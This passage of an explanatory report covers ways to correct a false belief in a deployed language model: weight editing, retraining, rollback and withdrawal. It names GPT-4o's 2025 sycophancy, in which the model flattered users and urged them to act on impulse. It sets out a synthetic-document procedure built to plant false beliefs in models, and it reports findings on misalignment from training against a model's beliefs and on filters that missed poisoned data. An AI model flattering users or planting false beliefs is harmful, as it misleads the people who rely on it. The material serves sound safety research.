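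In the same experiment, giving the model correct documents worked better than editing it. The unedited model gave the new answer 88.5% of the time when Gu and colleagues supplied text supporting that answer, compared with 79.4% for the model edited with AlphaEdit and given no text. Combining the two raised the figure to 93.5%. A developer who can control the text a model is given would gain only a little from editing the model as well.

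Edits also became less effective when the researchers changed the same facts again. They edited in the true answers, replaced them with false ones, then restored the true ones. The model edited with AlphaEdit picked the intended answer 79.4% of the time after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. If regulators changed the dose limit again, a second edit might not work as well as the first. Ordinary fine-tuning could also weaken an edit, since it may change the same weights. A developer should therefore repeat the tests after any further training.

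### Damage from repeated edits

A model in wide use will probably need more than one correction over time. Yang and colleagues simulated this by making 1,000 edits one after another to each of three models. Afterward, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly and got nearly all the unrelated questions wrong. Constrained fine-tuning kept an average of 40.5% of its corrections but severely damaged answers to unrelated questions. GRACE, which stores its edits in a separate component, left unrelated answers intact but corrected only about 2% of the errors.

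MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 changes at once, though its success rate stayed below 30%. A developer could therefore keep the original weights and apply the full list of corrections to them each time the list grows. This would avoid editing an already edited model, but the developer would have to test every correction again.

AlphaEdit holds up much longer. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed its main results at 2,000 edits, including a drop in the score for related facts from 89.5% to 69.0% on Llama 3 8B. They then continued to 10,000 edits. By 5,000, the new answer was more probable than the old one in only 49% of cases, about chance. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, eventually fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1. Llama also became worse at telling requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sound dangerous. Some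 results partly recovered between 5,000 and 10,000 edits, and GPT-J's recovered almost completely, but Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether the recovery was real.

They also found that models with 2,000 edits often wrote incoherent text, although the standard scores, which are based on the probabilities of the old and new answers, looked fine. They could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the published software caused this.

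AlphaEdit failed from the start on two of the newer models tested, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. The new answer was more probable than the old one in 48.9% of cases for Phi-3 and 45.3% for Gemma 2, compared with 99.8% for Qwen2.5 3B. Gemma 2 rescales the output of its feed-forward layers, which may break the assumption that a change to the matrix changes the output proportionally. Phi-3 combines matrices that other models keep separate.

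Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, tested how editing affects reasoning. They edited a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering, then gave it mathematics problems and other difficult tests. After 10 ROME edits, its average accuracy fell by only 2.7 percentage points, but after 100 it was close to zero. AlphaEdit caused hardly any loss after 100 edits.

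The edits worked less well on this model than on ordinary ones. An edit could make the correct word the most likely next word, but the model then often returned to the old fact as it reasoned. After a series of edits with AlphaEdit, the model correctly answered 46% of questions about the edited facts and 7.6% of questions about their consequences. A simple retrieval system that left the weights unchanged scored 90% and 45.3%. This is a serious weakness because many current models reason before they answer.

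Ren and colleagues propose an explanation for why small edits do so much harm. A model's internal activity varies a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. They measure the relative effect of an edit along a given direction as

relative change = √n × |c| / σ,

where c is the change that the edit makes along that direction, n is the number of sample texts, and σ (a singular value) measures how much the activity in those texts varies along it. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, σ ranges from about 4,900 down to 0.00004. A change that would be negligible along the strongest direction is therefore more than 100 million times larger, in relative terms, along the weakest. If successive edits push the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to their number.

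The formula does not show that the weak directions matter to the model's answers, and Ren and colleagues present their account as a testable hypothesis. They found that greater distortion correlated with fewer successful edits for ROME and MEMIT. They found no significant relationship for AlphaEdit, so something else may explain its failures.

### A few edits with a narrow target

Editing makes most sense when a developer has one stable, well-defined error to correct. Most of the damage appears after many edits, and Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects from single ones. An edit takes minutes, so engineers can try several versions, test each on a copy of the model, and release the best or none at all. Being able to test each edit makes a success rate of about 60% less discouraging. Editing also adds no computation when the model answers a question, whereas retrieval adds some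 delay to each answer.

Editing can also target a type of error instead of a single fact. Models that help programmers sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can then publish a malicious package under the invented name for people to install. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, describe a method called BOUND that reduces this error. They tested it on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using prompts for which the model had invented a package in at least three of five attempts.

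BOUND first calculates which five matrices in the model most affect its preference for invented package names over real ones. It leaves those matrices unchanged and trains small additions to them, called adapters, on 50 prompts. The training rewards real names, penalises invented ones and discourages other changes in the model's output. This makes BOUND a hybrid of editing and fine-tuning. Unlike ROME, it doesn't calculate the new weights from a formula.

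BOUND cut the share of recommended packages that did not exist from 44% to 15% on prompts it had not trained on, averaged over the three models. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same examples reduced the share by 38%, compared with BOUND's 65%. Scores on a standard programming test changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. The share of invented packages was 43% higher when the researchers picked matrices at random, and almost quadrupled when they left out the penalty on invented names.

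The same experiments show that a crude edit can appear to succeed. With ROME, the share of Llama 3.1's answers that contained an invented package fell from 83% to 16%. But the share with at least one real package fell from 82% to 1%, so the model had mostly stopped recommending packages. MEMIT changed little. A developer who counted only the false answers would have preferred ROME to both MEMIT and BOUND on this model.

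BOUND's improvement carried over only partly to other tasks. The share of invented packages fell by 34% when the models wrote installation commands, but by 13% when they wrote whole programs. An edit to the false dose might likewise fail to correct the dosing calculator. On the difficult prompts, 15% of recommended packages were still invented, so a programmer would still need to check that each one exists.

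### Use in released products

No company in the public cases from 2024 to 2026 described earlier reported editing a model's weights to replace a fact. This is weak evidence about what companies do, because X never explained how it corrected Grok's ballot deadlines, and other developers may have made edits without announcing them.

The published experiments also offer little guidance to the developer of a leading commercial model. Slocum and colleagues worked on a model with 70 billion weights, but the other experiments used models with at most 20 billion, most of them several years old. Larger models might tolerate more edits, or the current methods might fail on their designs, as they did on Gemma 2's. Before releasing an edited model, a developer should expand the tests already described to include documents that still make the old claim and negated questions, and let the model finish every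 answer in its own words.

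## Can further training or retraining remove it?

Training gave the model its false belief, so the obvious remedy is to train it again. Like editing, this changes the model's weights, but engineers only have to choose the training texts rather than find where the model stores the fact. But a model does not always learn what a human reader would from a text, and some carefully worded corrections can teach it the falsehood.

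The three main options differ greatly in cost and delay. The delays in the table are rough estimates and leave out testing.

| Option | What the developer does | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on corrections | Trains the released model on short statements or answers that give the correct fact | Low | Hours to days |
| SDF | Trains the released model on thousands of varied documents that treat the correct fact as true | Low; writing the documents can cost less than $100 | Days |
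| New training run | Removes the falsehood from the training data and trains a new model from the beginning | Very high | Months |

### Short corrections

The simplest corrective data are sentences that state the right dose in different wordings. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this kind of training on facts about capital cities. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then on the true statements, and checked whether the models could use the restored facts.

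This check uses a guessing game. Each of eight cards names a city, and one of those cities is the capital of a given country. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits the answers. The rule still picks the right card if one answer is wrong, so a model that knows the capital should almost always win.

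In one experiment, the false statements had replaced the true ones in the earlier training. After correction, the model preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but the game ended on the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A model given the same corrective training without the earlier false training reached 88.4%. The game ended on the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so the corrected model had not simply returned to its old answers. Its answers to the yes-or-no questions had become nearly random.

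The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones. The game then ended on the right card 82.7% of the time after correction, compared with 88.8% before. Well-known subjects are probably closer to this case, because a false claim about them on the web appears among many true ones. For a rarely discussed medicine, though, the false dose may have been almost the only one in the training data. The correction experiments used a single model, so the size of the effect may differ in others, but they are a good reason to test the dosing calculator as well as the direct question.

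Further training that merely leaves out the falsehood does not help. After 2,048 training updates that never mentioned the affected countries, the model gave the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. A developer therefore can't expect a false belief to fade during routine updates.

Narrow training also lowers a model's general performance, even when the statements it trains on are true. In another of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters lost 4.4 percentage points on MMLU after training on false capitals, while a matched model trained on the true capitals lost 4.1.

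### Synthetic documents, step by step

Varied training text makes a correction more useful. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about as well as a model trained on varied documents, but used the fact much less in related tasks. They designed their SDF procedure to plant false claims, but it could be adapted to teach the correct dose.

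1. The developer writes a description of the facts, several paragraphs long. It covers the 20-milligram limit, the reason for it and its consequences, such as that prescribing software should reject a higher entry.
2. A language model lists kinds of document in which the fact could appear, such as textbooks and news articles, then proposes specific documents of each kind and writes them in full.
3. The language model criticises and revises each document, so that it agrees with the description and states the fact clearly. One round of revision improved the results, but a second did not.
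4. The developer puts the same short tag at the start of every document and excludes the tag itself from the text that the model learns to predict.
5. The developer adds an equal number of ordinary web pages.
6. The released model trains on the whole mixture by predicting each next token, as in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues trained an adapter and left the original weights unchanged.

The experiments used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. Writing them cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with a cheaper model. The models usually began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and implausible claims needed more. The documents' consistency and directness mattered most. It made no difference whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none, so a developer would gain little by attributing its corrections to a regulator.

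The web pages are included because a model trained on thousands of documents about one medicine also learns that the medicine is a likely topic of any text. Slocum and colleagues describe a model trained on a false claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, that brought up the drug when asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy. The web pages counteract this by keeping other topics in the training text. The tag also helps, because the model can learn to associate the constant mentions with the tag and still learn the fact.

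However, *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a set of notes from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes models that recalled a planted fact when asked but ignored it in other tasks. To make the models use the fact more, Apollo's researchers dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages. They also got better results with documents that resembled the task. But the developer of a product for the general public can't accept a model that keeps bringing up one medicine, so it should keep the web pages and include documents about the tasks that matter, such as writing dosing software.

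Someone also has to read the synthetic documents. Apollo's researchers found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in theirs. Some of their models also partly unlearned how to end an answer and trailed off into random text. This happened in 2% to 10% of responses from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, but almost never with Kimi K2.5.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects more systematically and attributes them to training on documents after post-training instead of before it. Across five false claims, SDF reduced Qwen3-14B's average score on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and tool use from 78.9 to 63.6. SDF also made invented things seem real to the model, an effect the paper calls "reality drift". After training on documents meant to give it new habits, the same model's estimate of the chance that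 the Tyrell Corporation from the film *Blade Runner* exists rose from 3% to 53%. True corrections might cause less drift, because their documents do not need invented companies or people, but the paper did not test true corrections.

A developer could largely avoid reality drift by adding the documents before post-training and then repeating post-training, though it would have to do this again after every change to the documents. Nutter and colleagues propose a shortcut called grafting. The developer trains the base model on the documents and adds the resulting change in the weights to the released model:

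corrected model = released model + (base model after SDF − base model before SDF).

Grafting planted the five false claims somewhat less strongly than ordinary SDF (82 against 93 on a 100-point scale) but kept the average test score at 78.1. In an experiment that planted a habit instead of a fact, the same weight change also worked when the researchers added it to later versions built on the same base. In a recall, one correction might therefore work for several snapshots, but outsiders can prepare it only if the developer has published the base model.

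### Documents that label the claim as false

The corrective documents described so far state only the truth. In May 2026, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues reported that quoting a falsehood and marking it as wrong, as a newspaper correction does, barely works in training. They call this effect Negation Neglect.

They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences before and after each document warning that the content was false and nobody should believe it. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion weights, on each claim and asked 50 questions about it. Some of the questions tested whether the model would stand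 by the claim or was only repeating it.

| What the model received | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents that treat the claim as true | 92.4% |
| Training on the same documents with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| Training on documents with warnings and an account of what really happened | 39.9% |
| Training on documents that deny the claim within the sentence (two claims) | 0% and 7% |
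| Documents with warnings in the prompt, without training | 15.3% |

The model mostly rejected the claims when the labelled documents were in its prompt, so it could understand the warnings, but it did not learn them in training. Putting a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim changed little, and belief remained substantial even when the documents named the real winner of the race. GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B showed the same effect. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, training on documents that called a claim fictional or gave it a 3% probability raised belief from 12% to more than 97%. Slocum and colleagues had already noticed that a disclaimer at the start of a document did not reliably prevent belief.

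Mayne and colleagues argue that training tends towards solutions in which the model treats the claim as true. To test this, they trained the smaller Qwen model on labelled documents about an eruption of Mount Vesuvius in 2015, and on 150 questions with answers that denied the eruption or did not mention it. This model learned to predict the documents as well as one trained without the extra answers, but it did not adopt the claim, so predicting the documents did not require believing in the eruption. When the researchers dropped the extra answers and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the eruption rose quickly. They leave open why models have this tendency.

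For the invented medicine, the safest corrective document simply gives the limit as 20 milligrams. The developer should not reuse the misprinted leaflet with a warning on top. If a document has to mention the old figure, the denial belongs in the same sentence, as in "the limit is not 40 milligrams".

Even that wording has a small side effect. The 7% in the table comes from documents saying that an invented person, Brennan Holloway, "is not a dentist". The model trained on them denied in open answers that Holloway was a dentist, but still tended to write "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence. A model trained on many denials of the old dose might similarly put 40 into an empty field on a form.

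Mayne and colleagues started with models that rejected the claims. The invented model already believes the false dose, so labelled documents could hardly strengthen that belief much. They might just fail to correct it, while the training still caused side effects.

### The proposal to immunise models

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes "model immunization", in which developers deliberately fine-tune a model on false claims, each labelled as false and paired with a correction. Like the dose in a vaccine, the falsehoods are only a small part of the training text, ideally 5% to 10%, and developers keep them separate from the data that teach the model facts.

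The researchers mixed 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science, taken from fact-checkers, with 30,609 truthful questions and answers. They trained four models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights on this mixture. The models then rejected an average of 76.0% of 200 false claims that were not in the training data, up from 45.8%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and MMLU scores fell by only half a point. When the training covered only health claims, a model rejected 84% of new health claims and about 65% of political and scientific ones.

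| | Negation Neglect | Model immunization |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | Invented, with one claim per model | 1,611 real claims in each model |
| Form | Documents that assert the claim, with warnings around them | A claim followed by its correction |
| Models | Up to 397 billion weights or more | Up to 8 billion weights |
| What the test measured | Belief in the claim from the training text | Rejection of other false claims |

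The two results could both be correct, because a model could become more sceptical in general and still absorb some of the claims it trained on. Raza and colleagues do not report testing whether the models believed the 1,611 claims themselves. They also did not measure how often the models wrongly rejected true claims, although they name excessive refusal as a risk. A higher rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer believes a particular falsehood.

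The training format probably matters too. In question-and-answer training, developers usually train a model to predict only the answer. If the false claim is in the question, the model is trained to produce the correction but not the falsehood. Negation Neglect trained the model to predict every sentence of a document that asserted the claim. Two smaller results support this explanation. When Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and did not train the model to predict that paragraph, the model did not adopt the claim at all. Slocum and colleagues planted false claims with synthetic conversations and found that excluding the users' messages from training weakened the belief.

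*Represented but misread* (2026) describes two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, that called almost every negated statement about a city and its country false, including the true ones. Inside both models, a measure of truth derived from simple statements depended on whether the city was in the country, regardless of the "not". Fine-tuning on example answers corrected the models' replies. Learning to predict raw text may therefore link a medicine to a number even when the text denies the link, while question-and-answer training teaches a model how to use the denial.

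The studies also differed in how much of the training text was about each claim. Raza and colleagues mixed 1,611 claims into a much larger amount of truthful text, while Mayne and colleagues trained each model on many documents about a single claim. An experiment that used the same claims, models and tests with both formats could show which difference matters most. Until then, a developer that wants to train on the falsehood should put it in the user's question and train the model only on the corrected answer.

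### Training a model against what it takes to be true

A correction could also make the model misaligned, meaning that it gives harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. The correction trains the model to write something that contradicts its existing belief, and Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that this kind of training can cause misalignment.

Researchers sorted wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, all harmless in content, into five levels of wrongness. Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on mildly wrong mathematics, and to more than 60% after training on the most absurd mathematics. Training on the other subjects produced the same pattern, and the models mostly kept their general abilities.

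The second experiment is closer to a recall because it changed one fact at a time. The researchers chose 12 facts that the model clearly believed, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and wrote two sets of training answers for each. For one set, they told a model to assert a false outcome (Remain won) and never admit it was false. For the other, they gave the model a coherent account of a world in which Remain had won. They removed these instructions before training, so the trained models saw only questions and answers.

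All the trained models asserted the false outcome. To find out what they still represented as true, the researchers used a probe like those described earlier and calculated

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) ÷ standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts.

A high value means that the model gives one answer while its internal activity still favours the other. With the first set of answers, surviving belief correlated closely with misalignment, at 0.96 on one group of test questions and 0.77 on another. The coherent account led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and for most facts the probe then favoured the false outcome. The danger seems to arise when a model gives the new answer while still representing the old one as true.

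Filters could not have alerted the developer to the false data. Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, flagged at most 2.2% of the answers in any of the false datasets, although it and a second filter caught 76% to 99% of openly harmful training data.

A true correction could run the same risk, because the hypothetical model has learned that 40 milligrams is right and 20 is wrong. The risk should be highest if the belief is firm and the developer trains on answers without explanation. Training on documents that explain the 20-milligram limit and its consequences should lower the risk, because they give the model more reason to adopt the limit. This is all inference, since Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not correct a real false belief or test SDF, and they left out events after the model's cutoff. A developer can check with little effort by asking the model the same unrelated questions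 before and after the correction, and by using a probe to see which dose the model now represents as true.

### A new model from cleaned data

A new training run avoids these conflicts, because the new model has no old belief to overcome. The developer removes or corrects the documents that contain the false dose, then repeats pretraining and post-training. Hardly anyone would do this for one fact, so in practice developers make the correction when they train the next model they had already planned. Anthropic's prompt sentence about Trump became unnecessary with a new model, though probably because the training data was newer, not because it had been cleaned.

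Cleaning is hardest when a falsehood is widespread. A keyword search has the same gaps as an output filter, as Tian and Rizoiu's second case shows. Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson, often giving the number as 183. In fact, the police had taken some kind of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, 15 asserted arson arrests, but only seven of those gave the number 183. The researchers also wrote passages that gave the correct number, 24, but kept the phrase "arrests for arson". Models trained on these passages asserted the arrests in 58% of their answers, compared with 67% when the passages gave 183. A developer that deleted every text containing the wrong number would have left most of the problem.

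Fact-checks and retracted papers often reproduce the false claim in full under a notice, the format that failed in Mayne and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used fine-tuning. Pretraining may be less prone to this failure because it mixes such pages with many others on the same subject, and models evidently learn from it that Harry Potter is fictional. Still, adding plenty of text that states the correct dose is safer than relying on warnings.

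The old model's error can also get into the new model's training data. While the old model is in use, people copy its answers into articles and forum posts, and programmers publish code that it wrote, including dosing calculators with a limit of 40. The next collection of web text may include all of this. The copies will look like independent sources, and they may vary more in wording and language than the original error did. The developer could exclude pages published after the old model's release, but the new model's knowledge would then be more out of date. If the developer also uses the old model to write training text for the new one, the false dose can pass between them directly. It is unclear how often this happens with a specific fact.

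More pretraining does not reliably remove the false belief either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests whether a model follows what is true or what merely sounds true. The researchers showed the model examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked it about surprising truths and common misconceptions. As pretraining went on, the model switched back and forth between the two tendencies instead of steadily improving. A developer should therefore test the new base model for the old false belief before post-training begins, while adding documents is still fairly easy.

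## Can the model be rolled back or withdrawn?

Training a corrected model may take months. In the meantime, the developer can stop serving the faulty one by rolling back to an earlier version or withdrawing the model. Both can take effect within about a day, and neither requires the developer to know why the model gives the false answer. But a rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the false belief, and a withdrawal takes away everything else customers use the model for.

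### When an earlier version helps

Suppose the invented model gave the correct limit of 20 milligrams until an update in May, and has given 40 since then. Restoring the April version would correct the answer to the direct question, the answer to the Spanish one and the dosing calculator all at once. If the April version had also given 40, restoring it would not correct the error.

Successive versions of a model are often similar. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update involved new post-training. Versions built on the same base model probably share any falsehood it learned, so a rollback is more likely to remove a false belief that came from post-training than one that came from the base model.

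Rolling back a model to fix an outdated belief usually makes things worse, because the earlier version tends to have older training data. For example, going back from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6 would restore a model that denies Trump is president unless its system prompt corrects it. A rollback also undoes the update's improvements, which may include corrections to other false beliefs. Before rolling back, the developer should therefore run its full set of tests on the earlier version, not just the questions about the dose.

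### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented rollback of a widely used model was a response to flattery, not a false belief. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

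OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Roughly five days passed between the start of the update and the end of the rollback.

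OpenAI could roll back the GPT-4o update without first settling what had caused the model's flattery, and it was still investigating afterwards. At first, the system prompt looked like the cause. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) showed that the faulty prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that this prompt had unintended effects and that the company had "found an antidote". OpenAI later attributed the problem to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

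The tests before release had missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers the company's biggest mistake to be trusting automated tests and user trials over its expert testers. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for its models has a section against sycophancy.

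A false dose could pass the same checks. Patients who don't know the limit have no reason to give a thumbs-down to a confident answer of 40. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had used its hallucination evaluations mainly to track progress, not to block a release. After the rollback, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to stop a launch, even on qualitative evidence alone. It began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

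OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It then promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. In a recall, these announcements would help customers work out which answers to recheck. A hospital that knew the false dose came from the May update could start by rechecking answers from May onwards.

OpenAI did not report in either of its posts how often the model flattered users before the update, during it and after the rollback. Its evidence that the rollback worked is that ChatGPT was running the earlier version again. That is reasonable evidence when people have already used the earlier version for weeks without the fault. It would be weaker for a false belief, because the earlier version might have given the same wrong answer without anyone noticing.

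### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a model that runs on company servers. The US government demanded the suspension because of a cybersecurity concern, not a false belief. The White House called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and demanded that it disable both models within roughly an hour and a half, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. A written order followed at 5:21 p.m.

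The order barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. IsDown's copy of Anthropic's status page, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), shows that the company announced this at 8:50 p.m., three and a half hours after the written order.

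Amazon, which also sells access to Claude models through its cloud service, posted a notice 36 minutes later that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions (Pingoru, *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia*, 2026). Withdrawal can therefore cover places that a system-prompt patch misses, including the API and other companies' clouds.

Customers had almost no time to prepare. By the next morning, requests for Fable 5 were failing at Netlify, which hosts websites and applications, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told its customers that it did not know if or when the model would return. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access.

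It is hard to tell how much damage the suspension of Fable 5 did. Birchall (2026), in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*, puts the number of Anthropic's business customers at more than 300,000, but not all of them used it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that its other models kept running, so many customers could presumably switch to one of those. If a model were recalled over a false belief, though, an older model from the same developer could give a hospital the same false dose.

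Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) makes the same point about two earlier withdrawals. Microsoft shut down the chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta shut down the model Galactica after three days because of hallucinations. The paper raises the concern that companies will hesitate to withdraw models that many other products rely on. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for a year would probably cause much more disruption than withdrawing Fable 5 did.

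Access came back in stages. On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on July 1, though subscribers' use was limited for the first week. Anthropic promised to restore it on partners' clouds as soon as possible. A developer that had corrected a false belief could also restore access gradually, starting with customers who could check the answers.

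### Responses short of a shutdown

Ending all access because of one wrong dose would usually be disproportionate. O'Brien and colleagues describe responses that developers can combine, ranging from restrictions on particular users to a complete shutdown. They were concerned with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and illustrated the responses with invented scenarios. The last column of the table applies their categories to the false dose.

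| Response | Examples from the framework | Likely effect on the false dose |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block certain users, or keep access only for approved ones | Patients lose access, while pharmacists who check each dose keep it. |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | Fewer people see the false dose, but the residual error rate stays the same. |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter outputs, or stop customers from fine-tuning the model | A filter can block many dosing answers and leave other topics alone. |
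| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or limit the tools that the model can use | Medical products must stop using the model, if the developer can identify them. |
| Shut down | Remove the model from the market, cut its power, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review | All answers stop, but only from copies that the developer controls. |

If the model gives a wrong drug dose, the most suitable response is probably to restrict medical answers or medical uses, since most customers could then carry on as before. But the developer may not know which customers have built medical products. O'Brien and colleagues point out that paying customers are easier to identify than the people who use those customers' applications. A programmer who asks an ordinary coding assistant for a dosing calculator might never appear on a list of medical users.

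Their framework also allows a developer to keep serving approved customers when it cuts off everyone else. In a milder version, one of their scenarios has the company limit how many prompts customers can send per hour but exempt approved emergency services and energy companies. With the false dose, it is hard to decide whether to favour critical customers, because a hospital might suffer most from losing the model but also from continuing to use it.

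O'Brien and colleagues recommend reducing that conflict by arranging fallbacks in advance, such as a simpler system or a human operator, and by writing the right to restrict access into customers' contracts. For the false dose, users could fall back on the official label and a pharmacist. In their shutdown scenario, the company tests its fix, possibly with outside experts, before restoring service.

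A developer may still delay because customers could leave for a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be necessary to counter this.

The framework excludes open-weight models because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" once other people hold the weights. Even for models that developers keep on their own servers, it recommends caution about giving partners access to the weights.

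### Copies that survive a withdrawal

Pinned snapshots are the easiest copies to deal with because they usually run on servers that the developer or its partners control. But they are easy to overlook, because replacing the model in an app does not by itself change the dated snapshots that API customers call. OpenAI's rollback changed the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which was a custom one according to Willison. The developer of the invented model would need to list every snapshot still in service and test each one for the false dose. O'Brien and colleagues' definition of removal from the market also allows for withdrawing earlier versions when it is unclear whether they share the fault.

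A developer cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, as was the case when Google removed Gemma from AI Studio. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask websites to stop offering the old one, but people who have the old weights can keep using them.

The developer can withdraw fine-tuned copies that customers made through its own service, and O'Brien and colleagues include this among their responses. It cannot withdraw copies that people made from downloaded weights.

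Fine-tuning on another subject is unlikely to have removed the false belief. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, false beliefs about countries' capitals persisted through further training that never mentioned those countries. Replacing a fine-tuned copy's weights with corrected ones would discard the fine-tuning, so the owner would have to repeat it on the corrected model or correct the copy separately.

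Later models may also have learned the false dose from training text the withdrawn model wrote. OpenAI says it fine-tunes new versions partly on responses written by people or existing models. Other companies may have trained models on the withdrawn model's answers, perhaps without telling the developer. The developer can search its own training data for the false dose, but it would have to rely on other companies to search theirs.

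### False claims that outlast their source

A falsehood can keep spreading through answers that people or software have saved, even after the model that wrote them is no longer in use. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with some independence, may have saved the false dose in its notes or published it on a web page that other agents read.

In October 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues simulated something similar in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. Most of their networks had six agents, five of them "honest" and one instructed to promote a false claim. The researchers made up 540 such claims, all about things that do not exist. In each round, the agents searched a simulated web, read messages from other agents, and accepted the claim, rejected it or remained uncertain. They then updated their private memories, and any honest agent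 that had accepted the claim published an article supporting it.

Ten models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims when asked about them directly. After ten rounds in a network, the share of honest agents that accepted the claim ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could exchange messages. Newer commercial models did better than most but were still vulnerable, averaging 39.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 50.4% for GPT-5.5.

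To test whether a false belief would persist without its source, the researchers removed the promoting agent after round five but left its articles on the simulated web and the honest agents' memories intact. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by at most 0.8 percentage points at every level of plausibility, in networks of either Qwen3-8B or Llama 3.1 8B. Keeping the promoter active would have raised acceptance by no more than 2.6 points, so by then the claim hardly depended on the agent that had introduced it.

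Yu and colleagues also compared two precautions in place from the start with two corrections that began after the promoter had gone. The percentages are for networks of Qwen3-8B.

| Measure | Honest agents that accept the claim | Claims that every honest agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
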